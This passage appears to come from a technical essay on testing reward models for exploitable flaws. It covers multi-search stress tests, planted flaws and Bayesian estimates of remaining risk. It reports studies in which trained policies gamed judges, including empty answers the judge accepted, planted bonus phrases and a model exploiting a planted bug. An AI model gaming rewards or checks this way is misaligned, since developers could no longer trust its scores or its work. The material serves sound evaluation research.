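Disagreement also poorly predicts the quality of ordinary responses. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiment with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 for responses from the starting model and −0.70 for adversarial ones. A penalty for disagreement would therefore mostly add noise until the policy had moved far from the starting model.

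Ensembles are now mainly a baseline for newer methods, and recent work shows why shared errors remain a problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier attempts to fix them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. When two responses had similar content, WARM preferred the one containing the keyword "AI" 96.8% of the time.

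### A test procedure

None of these defenses makes a low hacking rate informative by itself. The procedure below combines lessons from image classifiers and reward models.

1. State the budget. This includes the starting model, the KL coefficient, the number of responses the search may score, the maximum length, and whether the search can see gradients or test code.
2. Decide what will count as a hack and who will confirm it. Say whether a hack must outscore the best honest answer, since only such hacks threaten an ordinary run.
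3. Vary the strength of the search and plot the results. Change the number of steps, the samples per prompt, the KL penalty and the length limit, and repeat each setting with several random seeds.
4. Run several searches that work in different ways, such as ordinary training, a policy that looks for disagreement, edits to bad answers, and scrambled text. For automatic tests, add an agent that reads the code.
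5. Combine the searches prompt by prompt and report the worst confirmed result for each.
6. Repair what the searches found, then search again with a method that played no part in the repair.

Step 3 matters because testing with a single search budget can lead a developer to think the problem is nearly solved when it isn't. Tamber and colleagues hardened a retriever, a model that scores documents for a search engine, and attacked it with typos and word edits. The attack succeeded 9% of the time when the search could try about 8,000 versions of each text, and 78% of the time when it could try about 131,000.

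A flaw in a reward model can also go unnoticed by chance. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes ten training runs on mathematics problems, all with the same judge model but different random seeds. In five of them, the policy collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted, many of them empty, so a developer who trained only once would have had an even chance of missing the collapse. With a hardened judge, none of ten runs collapsed, and the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42.

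For step 5, let $h_{is}$ be 1 if search $s$ found a confirmed hack on prompt $i$, and 0 otherwise. The figure to report for $N$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_s h_{is}$$

Suppose three searches succeed on 30, 40 and 25 of 100 prompts, and at least one search succeeds on 70 of them. The average success rate is 32%, but the scorer is exploitable on at least 70% of prompts. Counting a prompt as exploitable if any search succeeds also accumulates false alarms. If each of five searches wrongly reports a hack on 2% of prompts, independently of the others, the combined false-alarm rate is $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$, so someone has to confirm the hacks before the results are combined.

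Repairs to automatic tests need two checks. Rajan counted a new test as a repair only if the reference fix passed it and the exploit failed it. These checks confirm that the test blocks one exploit without rejecting correct work, but another search is needed to find out whether other exploits remain.

### The warning signs, applied to reward models

Some of the five signs of masked gradients apply to reward models better than others. Most work better on the proxy reward than on the hacking rate, because training optimizes the proxy reward.

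| Warning sign in image tests | Check on a reward model | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many | A short run reaches a higher proxy reward than a long one | Good |
| Black-box beats white-box | A search that uses only scores beats one that uses gradients | Weak |
| An unlimited attack sometimes fails | With no KL penalty or length limit, the search can't match a known high score | Weak |
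| Random guessing beats the attack | Plain sampling finds a higher score than training did | Good |
| A larger limit doesn't help | A looser KL penalty or a longer run doesn't raise the proxy reward | Good for reward, weak for hacking |

A long run passes through the same stages as a short one, so if its best proxy reward is lower, the optimization has probably gone wrong. A lower hacking rate isn't a warning sign in the same way, because the longer run may have replaced a hack with better honest work.

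Gradient searches over text often fail even when the scorer doesn't block them. The second check is therefore a reason to ignore a failed gradient attack, such as the one Tiwari and colleagues ran on Qwen-7B, but it doesn't show that the scorer masks its gradients.

The third check is much less informative here because an unlimited attack is not guaranteed to succeed, as it is with images. There may be no bad answer that outscores every good one. A search with no limits on its text could at least write the best-scoring answer already known, so if it scores lower, it was poorly optimized. But a search that matches that score may only have found a good answer.

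For the fourth check, the developer should sample from the starting model and compare the two searches' highest scores after each has scored the same number of responses. Random text is a poor substitute because it gave little indication of the gibberish that outscored GPT-5.

A flat hacking rate, as in the last row, has at least two possible explanations. The scorer may be sound, or the budget may still be too small for the hack to appear, as it was for the one-in-a-million hack at the larger KL coefficients.

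As with images, none of these checks will show a flaw that every search misses.

### Planting a flaw

A planted flaw avoids this problem because the developer knows the answer in advance. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for image classifiers, and a version for reward models could work like this:

1. Copy the scorer and add a bonus to any response that has some feature unrelated to quality, such as a particular phrase.
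2. Check that the budget allows a policy to exploit the bonus.
3. Run the original search on the altered scorer without changing any settings.
4. Record whether the search finds the flaw, then repeat with flaws of different kinds, sizes and degrees of rarity.

The second step follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the starting model writes the phrase with probability $p$, the bonus is $b$, and all responses otherwise score the same, the best policy uses the phrase in a share

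$$q = \frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

of its responses. Take a phrase that appears once in 10,000 responses and earns a bonus of 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy uses it 1.5% of the time, so a run that rarely uses it may have been searching perfectly well. At $\beta = 0.04$ the figure is 96%, and a run that never uses it has missed something within its budget.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes close to this test, although its aim was to study how hacking develops. A language model scored each response, and a second judge added 0.5 if it found a planted feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. The researchers planted each one separately in two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions, and trained a small policy with GRPO in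 each of the eight cases. Counting from the steps at which they judged hacking to have begun gives the following:

| Training steps | Planted flaws that training had found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 8 |
| 100 | 2 of 8 |
| 200 | 3 of 8 |
| 400 | 4 of 8 |
| 500 | 6 of 8 |

A developer who stopped at 100 steps would have missed three quarters of the flaws. Training never found the blessings in the instruction tasks or the layout in the health questions, although the policy could produce both. When asked directly, it wrote a suitable blessing in 98.67% of trials and the right layout in 66%. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare in those tasks for training to discover them in time.

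Hacking started sooner when the bonuses were larger. For one flaw, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of hacking from step 133 to step 70. The flaw that took longest to exploit was a bonus for self-praise, which was correlated with poor work in the model's early responses. A good set of planted flaws should therefore include small bonuses and bonuses for features that usually appear in bad answers, because finding only large, common flaws is an easy test of a search method.

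Other researchers plant exploits to measure how finished models behave. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid exploits in text games and automatically recorded whenever a model used one. GPT-5.4 mini never opened a file containing the solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 40% of trials. In a series of word games where models remembered earlier rounds, the first hack often came only after several games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the same idea to command-line tasks.

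These rates depend on both a model's ability to find exploits and its willingness to use them. A model that never opens the solution file may have failed to find it, or may have seen it and left it alone. To test how well an agent can find exploits in such an environment, a developer would have to instruct it to look for them or train it on the reward.

Zimmermann and colleagues used random guessing to check that their test was not too easy. For a reward model, the equivalent check would compare the search with plain sampling from the starting model. If sampling finds the planted flaws just as often, finding them is little evidence that the search is effective.

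A defense with a detector, such as the auditor, needs two tests. In one, the attack must find planted examples that the detector accepts. In the other, it must find examples that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will tend to miss the flagged examples. One published attack of this kind scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack that took the detector into account. It scored 99% and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

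An attack's failure on the test weakens only a negative result, where the attack found nothing. Four of the improved attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined also failed the test, even though they had already broken the defenses they targeted. Similarly, a confirmed reward hack still counts even if the search that found it was poor.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a team trains a policy for 200 steps, has a judge check 1,000 of its responses and finds no hacks. If the judge is reliable, the team can be 95% confident that this policy hacks in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. This result doesn't show that the reward model is safe for longer training runs, which the team would also like to claim.

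To test the search, the team plants 20 flaws, one at a time, all of them exploitable within the budget. The same 200-step run finds 3 of the 20. If a natural flaw is as hard to find as a planted one, the run would miss it 85% of the time. Say that the team thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of such a flaw. After a run with no hacks, that chance is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.46$$

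The clean run lowered the team's estimated probability that the reward model has a flaw from 50% to 46%, which is too small a drop to support a claim that the model is safe. Even a reward model with five such flaws would produce a clean run 44% of the time, if the run finds or misses each one independently.

The team then trains for longer, adds two other kinds of search and finds 19 of the 20 planted flaws. If this stronger search also finds no natural hacks, the same calculation gives about a 5% chance that a flaw remains. But twenty flaws are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the share that the search can find runs from 75% to almost 100%. If the share is 75%, the chance that a flaw remains is 20%.

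The calculation also holds only if natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. A planted bonus for a phrase is simple, while the gibberish that outscored GPT-5 scored highly only in very long responses. If the stronger search is half as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one, a clean result lowers the chance of such a flaw only from 50% to 34%.
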